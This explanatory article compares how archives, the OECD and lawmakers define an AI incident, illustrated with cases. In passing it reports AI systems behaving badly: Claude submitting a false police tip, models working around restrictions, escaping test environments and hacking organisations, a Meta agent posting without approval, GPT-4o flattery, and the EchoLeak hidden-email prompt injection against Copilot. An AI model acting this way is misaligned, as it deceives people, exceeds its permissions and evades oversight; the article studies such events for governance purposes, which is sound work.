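# What Counts as an AI Incident and Who Decides

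## What AI incident records are for and who keeps them

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm. Some definitions also include harm that nearly happened. Archivists, researchers, regulators and AI companies keep records of such events to find recurring failures, estimate how often AI goes wrong, and determine when a company must tell a government about a problem. Because their definitions differ, one may record an event as an incident, another may class it as something less serious, and a third may not record it at all.

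On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on one of the cases, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. It had never reached an investigator, and the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

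The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists the false tip in the Philadelphia case as an incident. Entry 1751, on its *Police departments* page, describes a risk that the tip would mislead investigators. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm. Since no detective read the tip, it fits more easily under the OECD's term "hazard", though the time police spent tracing it was arguably a small harm. California's law on the most capable AI models requires developers to report only a short list of grave events, and nothing in the published account of the Philadelphia case comes close to them. Anthropic itself made the case public on 9 October in a report on several cases of unintended behaviour, most of which it attributed to "persistence", its word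 for a model working around a restriction when it should stop.

### Recording failures so that they do not recur

The idea of an incident archive comes from aviation. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the founding paper of the AI Incident Database (AIID), argued that AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory of them. In aviation, investigators record accidents and lesser events in a shared database, together with flight data and expert findings. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor credits this practice with part of the improvement. It is hard to tell how large a part, since aircraft safety systems and pilot training also improved over those decades.

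A second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws in software. Each flaw has a number, so specialists in different organisations know they are discussing the same one. The AIID adopted this practice for incidents. McGregor imagined a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches the archive for "translate" and finds that a system once translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", after which the user was arrested. The officer can then plan for that kind of error before launch, for instance by labelling the text as a machine translation.

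McGregor notes one limit of the analogy with aviation, which is that aircraft accidents share a well-defined setting, while people can apply AI to almost anything. Aviation files also rest on expert investigations, whereas most AIID entries rest on news stories and other public documents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), a review by people who run the archive, accepts that uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and technical details is unavoidable in this kind of record. The archive is therefore more useful for warning people that a type of failure occurs than for explaining why it occurred.

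Some of aviation's terms changed meaning when they were applied to AI. In aviation, an "accident" involves death or substantial damage, and an "incident" is an event that sharply raises the risk of one. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them in the process. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which harm occurred, which is closer to aviation's "accident."

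### Why one definition cannot serve every purpose

An archive's editors use its definition of an incident to decide what to keep. A definition that is too narrow excludes cases that a later designer might have learned from, while one that is too broad makes those cases hard to find. Mistakes about borderline cases do limited harm, because a reader can open a doubtful entry and set it aside. The AIID's editors can therefore add to their rules as new kinds of cases arrive.

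The same flexibility is a problem for statistics, because a change in the editors' rules changes the yearly total even when nothing else has changed. Mixing sources makes the problem worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, combined AIID entries, company reports of misuse attempts and harms they had stopped, and lawsuits into one index. The index does not separate near misses from actual harms, and the paper calls it a very noisy signal of how often the most advanced AI goes wrong.

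*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a legal definition fixes the obligations and liabilities of everyone from the developer of a model to the business that uses it. A gap in a legal definition is harder to repair than a gap in an archive, whose editors can add a missed case years later. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. California already had a law on reporting safety incidents, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that it did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the bill, called the gap a mistake.

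### Who keeps the records

A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The AIID uses the looser term "developer". A deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in a real setting. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was both. Definitions of "deployer" differ on whether private users count. The AIID lists a Florida woman as the deployer of ChatGPT because she used an image it had generated to report a burglary that never happened. The European Union's AI Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

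The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) work at the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation. Anyone may send them a case, and they decide whether to include it. For each event they accept, they write a short, numbered summary, called an incident record, and attach the news stories, court filings or company statements that document the event. In 2020 the record on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes held 18 of these reports. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs editors to record publicly documented allegations and to word each entry so that readers can tell an allegation from an established fact. The editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true. Between May and July 2026 they added the records numbered 1471 to 1618 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

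Unlike the AIID, which relies on editors, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on software. An OECD expert group started it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, to give policymakers evidence on AI harms as they occur. Language models sort a feed of world news into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, so an "OECD incident" from the monitor is usually a model's classification of press reports. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the OECD does not independently verify the information, and a notice on the entries warns readers not to present them as the OECD's official views.

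Under reporting laws, the company usually decides first whether an event is an incident. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within a set time of discovering it. Someone at the company therefore has to notice the event and judge whether it fits the legal definition. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, including ones the company missed or classified differently, but they rarely see what happens inside a developer's systems. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems similarly report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An authority can disagree with a company's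 reading of the rules only if it learns of the event.

Companies also disclose events that no statute requires them to report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described how Claude models had got out onto the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had found the cases by reviewing its own test transcripts, and it urged other AI laboratories to do the same. Such disclosures can reveal events that no journalist could have found, but the company decides which details to release. The AI Incident Database files events by date, yet according to its editor's note on *Incident 1627*, one of the three break-ins, Anthropic did not disclose when it happened, only that the cases went back as far as April.

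### The general definitions compared

The table lists the working definitions used by the AIID, the OECD and a third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). AIAAIC's curators also select cases by hand, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that they include controversies as well as incidents, and other forms of automation as well as AI.

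| Keeper and term | What it covers | Must harm have occurred? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: incident | An event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a role | No: near harm is enough | Atherton and McGregor |
| AIID: issue | An alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur, or that nobody has yet detected | No | Atherton and McGregor |
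| OECD: incident | An event or circumstance in which developing, using or a fault in an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed harm | Yes | OECD |
| OECD: hazard | An event or circumstance of the same kind that could plausibly lead to a listed harm | No | OECD |
| AIAAIC: incident | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and causes harm or may cause it | No: potential harm is enough | Sidhu and colleagues |

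The OECD's list of harms covers injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AIID's wording is looser because it also includes alleged harm and near harm, which is a chain of events that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not stopped it.

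The AIID classifies a near miss as an incident, while the OECD classifies it as a hazard. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues planned to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but changing the name alone would not remove this difference. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

The AIAAIC's definition has varied. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes a version that does not mention harm. Agarwal and Nene examined one entry about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions, which they thought failed the OECD's test. Such differences affect the size of a collection. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found 905 entries in the AIAAIC repository and 657 in the AIID.

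AIM defines an incident more narrowly than AIID does but covers service outages more widely, so a stricter definition does not guarantee a stricter record. AIM labelled the outage of Anthropic's Claude service on 23 June 2026 an incident, as the OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) shows. It did the same in July for an outage that lasted less than an hour. According to the machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), that outage disrupted no critical infrastructure and caused no other significant harm, yet AIM still labelled it an "AI Incident". Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to leave such outages out unless a source documents consequential harm.

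### From the first criteria to the reporting laws

Before the AIID, individuals kept lists of AI failures in shared documents and on the code-hosting site GitHub. The AIID opened to the public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and civil society groups. Zachary Arnold of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, contributed to its first criteria and definition.

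Within two years, those criteria had left a backlog. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, described at least nine reports on facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. None documented a misidentification, so the editors had no incident to file. One could argue that the systems infringed privacy simply by existing, but one would then have to ask whether the human guards would have done similar harm without them. Rejecting the reports would have left an important risk unrecorded, so McGregor and colleagues proposed the "issue" as a second tier for such material. They also expected it to help future regulators, because a company could disclose an event without conceding that it was an incident and leave the classification until later.

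The OECD was meanwhile looking for terms that governments could share. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) recounts how the OECD surveyed existing rules and databases and found that they differed on whether near misses count as incidents and whether an incident requires actual harm. The OECD published its definitions in May 2024, after more than 18 months of deliberation. Its *Name it to tame it* presents them as common reference points for regulators in different countries, with each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address.

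The EU AI Act of 2024 requires reporting of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 of 2025 requires reporting of "critical safety incidents". New York later replaced its own definition with California's, and by October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU, California and New York laws all define a narrow category of harmful or dangerous event, and none defines the word "incident" by itself.

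## Whether an AI system caused the event

All of these definitions, in both archives and statutes, require an AI system to have had some part in the event. Applying them means asking whether the thing involved was an AI system and whether it helped cause the harm. The answers can differ. For example, a company that builds AI can lose its employees' data because someone gave the wrong people access to a folder.

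### What counts as an AI system

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release. The word "infers" is important because it excludes a program that adds up a column of figures by a fixed formula but includes a spam filter, which has to infer from a message whether the recipient wants it. The EU AI Act uses nearly the same wording.

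The AIID's definition is broader. Atherton and McGregor start from abilities that people associate with human intelligence, such as perception, classification, prediction, reasoning and language use. They define an AI system as the whole arrangement in which such an ability plays a meaningful part, which may include sensors, databases, mechanical parts, human operators and an organisation's routines. Automated driving software and the car around it can count as one system, and so can a chatbot authorised to change customers' login details. Editors don't need to know which model was involved, as long as a source establishes that some AI capability was.

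This breadth affects the question of cause, because the more an editor counts as part of the system, the easier it is to conclude that the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a hospital's software ranks patients correctly by urgency and a clerk misreads the list. The mistake happened inside the system only if the system includes the clerk's routine as well as the software. To guard against this, Atherton and McGregor require the AI component itself to have helped cause the event. It isn't enough that an organisation calls its programme "AI", that someone collected the data to train a model, or that an AI company was involved.

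### Three tests of cause

The AIID and the OECD each have a test for whether an AI system caused an event. The European Commission proposed another in September 2025 in *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which covers the Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems. The table shows the wording of all three tests.

| Test | What must have contributed | Link to the harm | Errors by users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
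| AIID | An AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority | Without it, this specific harm would probably not have occurred in much the same way | No exclusion | Atherton and McGregor |
| OECD | The development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | It leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | No exclusion | OECD |
| EU draft | An incident or malfunction of a high-risk AI system | Without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred, or probably would not have | Excluded if unexpected | *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* |

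The AIID and the Commission both use what lawyers call a but-for test, which is met if the particular harm would not have happened without the AI system. Suppose a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to get money from her father. The fraudster might have robbed him another way, but the case still meets the test because the father would not have lost that money through that call without the cloned voice. Neither the AIID nor the Commission requires the AI system to be the only or main cause. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that calling a system "implicated" does not mean that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

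A but-for test works badly when something else would have produced the same harm, as human guards might have at the Israeli checkpoints. Atherton and McGregor give editors some discretion in such cases by describing implication more loosely, as an important role in the chain of events, and calling the but-for question "usually sufficient" as a practical check.

The OECD's definition does not require considering what would have happened without the AI system. It also sets no limit on "indirectly", so a remote contribution may count. Because AIM uses language models to apply the definition to news stories, a reporter's choice between "used in" and "caused" can affect how an event is classified.

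The EU draft is narrower than the OECD's definition in two ways. First, something has to have gone wrong with the system. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider promised in its documentation. The OECD counts mere "use", so a system that works as designed and still does harm falls within its definition but may fall outside the EU's. Second, the Commission would limit causation to cases in which people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee, which excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. However, the draft requires only a likely cause, so a provider can't put off a report until it has proof.

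### A data leak, a misread scan and a suicide

Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposed employees' data through conventional access controls, the settings that determine who can open a file. They place the case outside the AIID's scope because no AI component caused the exposure. The EU draft would exclude it for the same reason. The OECD's wording is less clear because it covers the development of AI systems. If the company had gathered the data to train a model, one could argue that developing the model led indirectly to a breach of employees' rights.

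WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* described a leak from a programme that monitored employees' laptops. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. If the fault lay in ordinary access permissions, the AIID's rule would exclude the leak, whatever Meta meant to do with the data.

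In the other case, which The Information reported in March 2026, a Meta engineer used an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer without approval, and employees then gained access to sensitive data they were not allowed to see. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about two hours. Meta confirmed the event but told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". The AI Incident Database's editors accepted the event as *Incident 1471*, whose title links the exposure to the agent's advice. The harm resembled that of the laptop leak, but this time an AI system's output triggered the failure.

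The simplest version of a case in which a wrong scan analysis misleads a doctor passes all three tests. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives it as an example of indirect causation, in which the system misreads the image, the doctor makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision, and the patient suffers harm. (In practice, many such cases would be handled under the EU's separate rules on medical devices.) The doctor's decision does not break the causal chain. The but-for test is harder to apply if the doctor might have missed the tumour unaided, because then the wrong analysis may have made no difference. Settling that would require knowing how doctors read similar scans without the software.

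The exclusion of unexpected errors is also hard to apply. If the provider documented the tool for adults and a doctor used it on a child, people could disagree about whether the provider should have foreseen this. If a doctor read "no abnormality" and skipped the usual second look, that mistake would hardly be unexpected, since hospitals buy such tools partly to save doctors' time. Another of the Commission's examples supports this reading. In it, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor fails to detect a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. But the draft does not define "unexpected", and the provider is the first to interpret the word.

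A suicide after long chatbot use is the hardest of the three cases. The messages may show that the chatbot encouraged despair or discouraged someone from seeking help, but they can't show what would have happened without it. Suicide usually has several causes, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a harmful response is not automatically an incident, and to look for factors such as reliance on what the chatbot wrote, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. An omission, such as never suggesting a crisis line, can also count, but the editor must then decide what the chatbot should have done.

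Because the AIID records allegations, a family's lawsuit that quotes the messages can support an entry without establishing what caused the death. The OECD's phrase "indirectly leads to" is also broad enough to cover such a death. The EU draft's test is harder to apply, because a company would have to judge whether the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had not failed. Someone could believe that the chatbot made the death more likely and still be unable to say that the person would probably have lived. The company might also argue that the person used its product in an unexpected way, but this argument is weak when many people use the chatbot for long personal conversations. The draft covers only high-risk systems, so its test would not apply to many chatbots.

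### Pollution and copyright

Building and running AI can also cause harm unrelated to a system's output. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, question three AIAAIC entries. One concerns smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, and another concerns industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. Agarwal and Nene argue that neither harm resulted from an AI application, so recording them as AI incidents is inaccurate. They say only that the third entry, a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when training their models, may not fit the OECD's definition.

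Excluding the smog and the waste, as they do, makes practical sense. A designer who searches an archive to learn how AI systems fail will learn nothing from a turbine's exhaust, and the remedy is cleaner power rather than a better model. The AIID's rule about the AI component would also exclude both.

The OECD's definition supports their argument less than they suppose. It covers the development of AI systems, and its list of harms includes environmental damage and breaches of intellectual property law. Copying protected works to train a model is part of developing it, so the copyright case fits well if the infringement took place. The smog arguably fits too, if the turbines powered the training or running of models. The waste is a weaker case, because Microsoft's data centres do many kinds of computing and someone would have to show that AI accounted for the dumping.

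Agarwal and Nene note that the AIAAIC repository emphasises broader effects such as job losses and environmental damage. Given that emphasis, it seems reasonable for its curators to keep entries on these effects, provided that they label them separately from harms that a system's behaviour caused. Without that label, anyone who counts every entry as an AI failure will overestimate how often AI systems fail.

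### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

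The US military used AI in the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the military struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence platform. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Whether Maven or Claude had any part in choosing the school as a target remains in dispute.

Press reports point to several causes. The Washington Post reported that the school was on a US target list and that planners may have mistaken it for a military site. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described a Pentagon review that reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system had all contributed. The article's headline mentions only the AI system. Palantir replied that there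 was no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the review's findings by 26 November.

The evidence about Claude is thinner. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. The journalist Karen Hao said on the US radio programme Science Friday that US officials had called it unlikely that AI was to blame. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also defended this use of Claude as consistent with the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA accused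 him of shifting blame to the military and complained that the public had no further information about AI's possible role.

Amodei's point about the human decision concerns responsibility. It does not settle what caused the event, just as the doctor's signature does not settle what caused the harm from the misread scan. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed. That would be evidence against a malfunction, but the OECD's definition also covers use, and the AIID's test does not require a defect. The EU's test does not apply here because the AI Act excludes purely military systems.

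Under a but-for test, the answer depends largely on how the school got on the list. If old intelligence put it there, planners without Maven might have bombed it too. If Maven selected or checked the target, or if the pace it made possible left people no time to check, the strike would probably not have happened in the same way. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. His account makes it plausible that the pace of targeting left too little time for checks in the campaign as a whole, but it is not evidence about this school.

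The AI Incident Database's editors worded *Incident 1492* cautiously. Its title contains both "purportedly" and "reportedly", and its description places Maven in the campaign's targeting process without claiming that Maven chose the school. The editors also attached a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was wrongly blamed. An automated classification on the same page is less cautious and lists AI as the main cause. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to reclassify or remove a record if later reporting no longer supports AI's involvement.

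AIM's software produced several entries on the strike, and they disagree about cause:

- OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from 13 March, has Maven's recommendations contributing to a mistaken attack.
- OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from 18 March, describes a fatal targeting error by an AI system, yet its label is "AI hazard" and its explanation denies that any direct harm occurred.
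- OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), from 14 April, has Maven "directly" contributing to the strike.
- OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), from 9 June, calls the event an incident "despite uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude.

The contradiction in the 18 March entry probably arises because AIM gives an event the most common label among its articles. The entry lists six articles, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The language models classed three as hazards, one as an incident and two as background. The 14 April entry, by contrast, overstates the evidence, because nobody had publicly established a direct contribution by then. Even the review that IBTimes UK described in September would support only the weaker claim that reliance on Maven was one cause among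 several. The AIID's cautious wording fits the available evidence better.

### Reporting a crash without judging its cause

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, avoids arguments about whether the system caused a crash. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Under the version that took effect on 16 June 2025, a company must report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

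The reporting rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the software was to blame. If a speeding driver runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the robotaxi's operator may have to report the crash. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact, which a company might otherwise describe as crashes under human control. Two people with the same vehicle data should agree on whether the rule applies, whereas they could more easily disagree under a but-for test.

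The disadvantage is that the reports include crashes the software did nothing to cause, so their number is not a count of AI failures. They can also miss a crash if the system switched off a minute earlier and left the driver unprepared. The method also requires a record of when the system was on and a clear moment of harm. Both are usually available for a car crash, but a chatbot user's decline over several months has no such moment. The method would not have helped much in Minab either, because Maven was in use throughout the campaign and every strike might have qualified.

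### The logs an investigator needs

To establish a cause, an investigator needs records that news stories rarely contain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records would help when an AI agent is involved. They divide possible causes into three groups:

- System factors arise from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
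- Contextual factors arise from the situation, such as an unclear task, excessive access to a user's accounts, or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

One event can have several causes. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. An outsider could place malicious text in an inbox Copilot could read, Copilot's filters did not stop the text, and the underlying model followed it. The public notices did not explain why the model followed it. The model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have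 recognised them as the attacker's and complied anyway, and the two problems might need different fixes.

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could decide such questions. Activity logs record and timestamp all of the system's inputs and outputs, including users' prompts, outside documents, and the model's written reasoning and actions. System documentation shows which version was running, how the developer had trained it and what had recently changed. Information about tools shows what the agent could do, which permissions it had and what errors occurred.

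An investigator with the same version and settings could also try to reconstruct the event. In the EchoLeak case, the investigator could run Copilot again without the hidden instructions and see whether it still disclosed the data. This would be close to an experimental but-for test, though it would test only the software's behaviour and not what a person would have done without the software.

Such evidence has limits even for the developer. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its output. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Despite having full access to the system, the company could conclude only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. Companies may also delete logs or never store them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept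 inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, Anthropic and OpenAI normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where agents handle riskier tasks such as financial decisions.

For Minab, the useful records would show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how old the underlying data were, whether anyone asked Claude about the site, and what the person who approved the strike saw. The US military, as the deployer, is the most likely to have those records. Amodei's answer to Bloomberg suggests that Anthropic did not have them.

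## Actual harm, near harm and possible harm

An AI system can contribute to an event that hurts someone, an event that nearly does, or a situation that could lead to someone getting hurt later. If a delivery robot knocks down and injures a pedestrian, the harm is actual. If a passer-by pulls the pedestrian out of the way, it is near harm, because the dangerous event took place but injured no one. If an engineer discovers that the robot's sensors fail in heavy rain, the harm is possible, because no dangerous event has happened yet.

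Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) record actual and near harm as incidents and possible harm as issues, while the OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which set out the OECD's definitions, classifies near misses as "hazards", along with risks that come from a system's design, training or operating context. A near miss in which a pedestrian is rescued and a risk from faulty sensors are therefore both hazards under the OECD's definitions.

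Dixon and Frase (2025), two researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), disagreed with that grouping. Their proposal for mandatory reporting, *AI Incidents*, keeps the OECD's definition of an incident but separates near misses from hazards. It defines a near miss as an event that could have led to harm but did not, either by chance or because someone or something intercepted it. Hazards are unsafe conditions, or "accidents waiting to happen".

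The table applies the three sets of definitions to seven cases. The AIID column follows Atherton and McGregor's guide, which discusses all seven, and the other two columns are interpretations of the definitions.

| Case | AIID | OECD | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearby worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Near miss |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if injury was plausible | Near miss, if "intercepted" covers the robot's own controls |
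| A bank employee stops a transfer to a fraudster who cloned a voice | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Near miss |
| A lawyer finds an invented citation in a private draft | Product error or issue | Hazard at most | Near miss at most |
| A lawyer files the invented citation in court | Incident | Incident, if it harmed someone's rights or property | Incident, on the same condition |
| A researcher reports a vulnerability that nobody has attacked | Issue | Hazard | Hazard |
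| A chatbot service goes down without serious consequences | Outside scope | Neither | Neither |

### The near-harm rule

Atherton and McGregor set two conditions for near harm. The AI system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and something independent of the system must have prevented that harm. A built-in safeguard that works as designed therefore does not normally count, which is why the two robots in the table get different results. The reasoning is probably that an automatic shutdown is part of normal operation, whereas the worker was near the power switch by luck.

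The rule is harder to apply when a person's job is to supervise the machine. The AIID can count human operators as part of an AI system, so a worker paid to watch the robot and press the stop button is arguably a built-in safeguard too. The same goes for a safety driver in a test car or a clerk who approves each of a model's decisions. The guide's example has a "nearby" worker, which suggests someone who happened to be there, but it doesn't settle the case of the paid supervisor. If editors read the rule strictly and counted supervisors as safeguards, they would leave out many events in which human oversight worked.

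The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits the rule reasonably well if the website's filter marked it as spam, because that filter was independent of Anthropic's model. An editor would still have to believe that the tip could easily have misled a detective if it had got through.

Public sources often leave it unclear whether harm occurred or was narrowly avoided. An early classification of AI Incident Database entries listed 41 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as "near miss" and 44 as "unclear/unknown".

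### Scams, citations, vulnerabilities and outages

According to Atherton and McGregor, a voice-cloning incident may begin when the fraudster uses the fake voice on a target, before any money moves. If a father is about to send money to someone who sounds like his daughter and a bank employee stops him, the case is near harm, provided that a source documents both the attempted transfer and the intervention. Under the OECD's definition, the event would be a hazard because the financial loss was only possible. However, the OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health, so the event could still be an incident if the call left the father badly shaken.

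Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers sometimes cite them. For the AIID, such an error can become an incident when it enters a consequential legal process, for instance when a lawyer files the document. The court and the opposing side then have to spend time on a case that does not exist, and the filing can qualify even if the lawyer later corrects it. An error found in a private draft is normally a product error or an issue.

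This treatment of drafts does not fit easily with the near-harm rule. Suppose a colleague spots the invented case ten minutes before the filing deadline. The colleague is independent of the software and has interrupted a chain of events that would readily have burdened the court, much as the bank employee interrupted the transfer. The word "normally" allows editors to accept such a draft. A practical reason to leave most drafts out is that nobody outside the law firm knows about them.

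A report that a system is vulnerable counts as an issue until someone attacks the system. The EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft's Copilot would be an issue as long as nobody had used it against a real target. A failed attack can still be near harm if it put a real target in credible danger and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented the damage. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against counting every blocked probe as near harm, because attackers test large numbers of systems automatically and most attempts come nowhere near succeeding.

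A service outage counts only if a source documents a serious effect, such as interrupted emergency care or a material financial loss. The number of complaints doesn't matter, because thousands of reports that a chatbot is down can show that the outage was widespread without showing that it hurt anyone.

### Issues and presumptive exclusions

The AIID created the "issue" category to deal with the backlog that included the Israeli checkpoint reports. McGregor and colleagues took the idea partly from software security, where specialists distinguish a vulnerability, a weakness in a program, from an exposure, such as a server that reveals private data. Engineers can fix a vulnerability before any data leaks.

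When the archive opened the category to readers in December 2022, McGregor and colleagues gave three examples of news stories that did not count as incidents. The first described a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could reportedly press charges with 97% accuracy. McGregor and colleagues thought harm was inevitable but had not happened yet. The second warned that deepfakes threatened online relationships but gave no specific case. The third reported that slight changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had exploited.

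An issue can be as serious as an incident. The AIID's definition of an issue includes harm that nobody has detected, and under the guide, statistical studies also count as issues if they show a pattern but identify no particular events. For example, a study showing that a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, but naming no applicants, would be an issue even though the tool had probably already harmed many people. Under the OECD's wording, by contrast, harm that has occurred counts as an incident whether or not anyone can identify the victims.

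The October 2026 guide also lists material that editors should presume is not an incident:

- forecasts, thought experiments and speculative scenarios
- general criticism of a product or technology
- benchmark failures, errors and invented facts that stay inside testing or private drafting
- demonstrations of an attack that cause no harm and put no outsider in credible danger
- routine downtime and ordinary inconvenience
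- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the intended use of some data
- aggregate claims that nobody can trace to identifiable events

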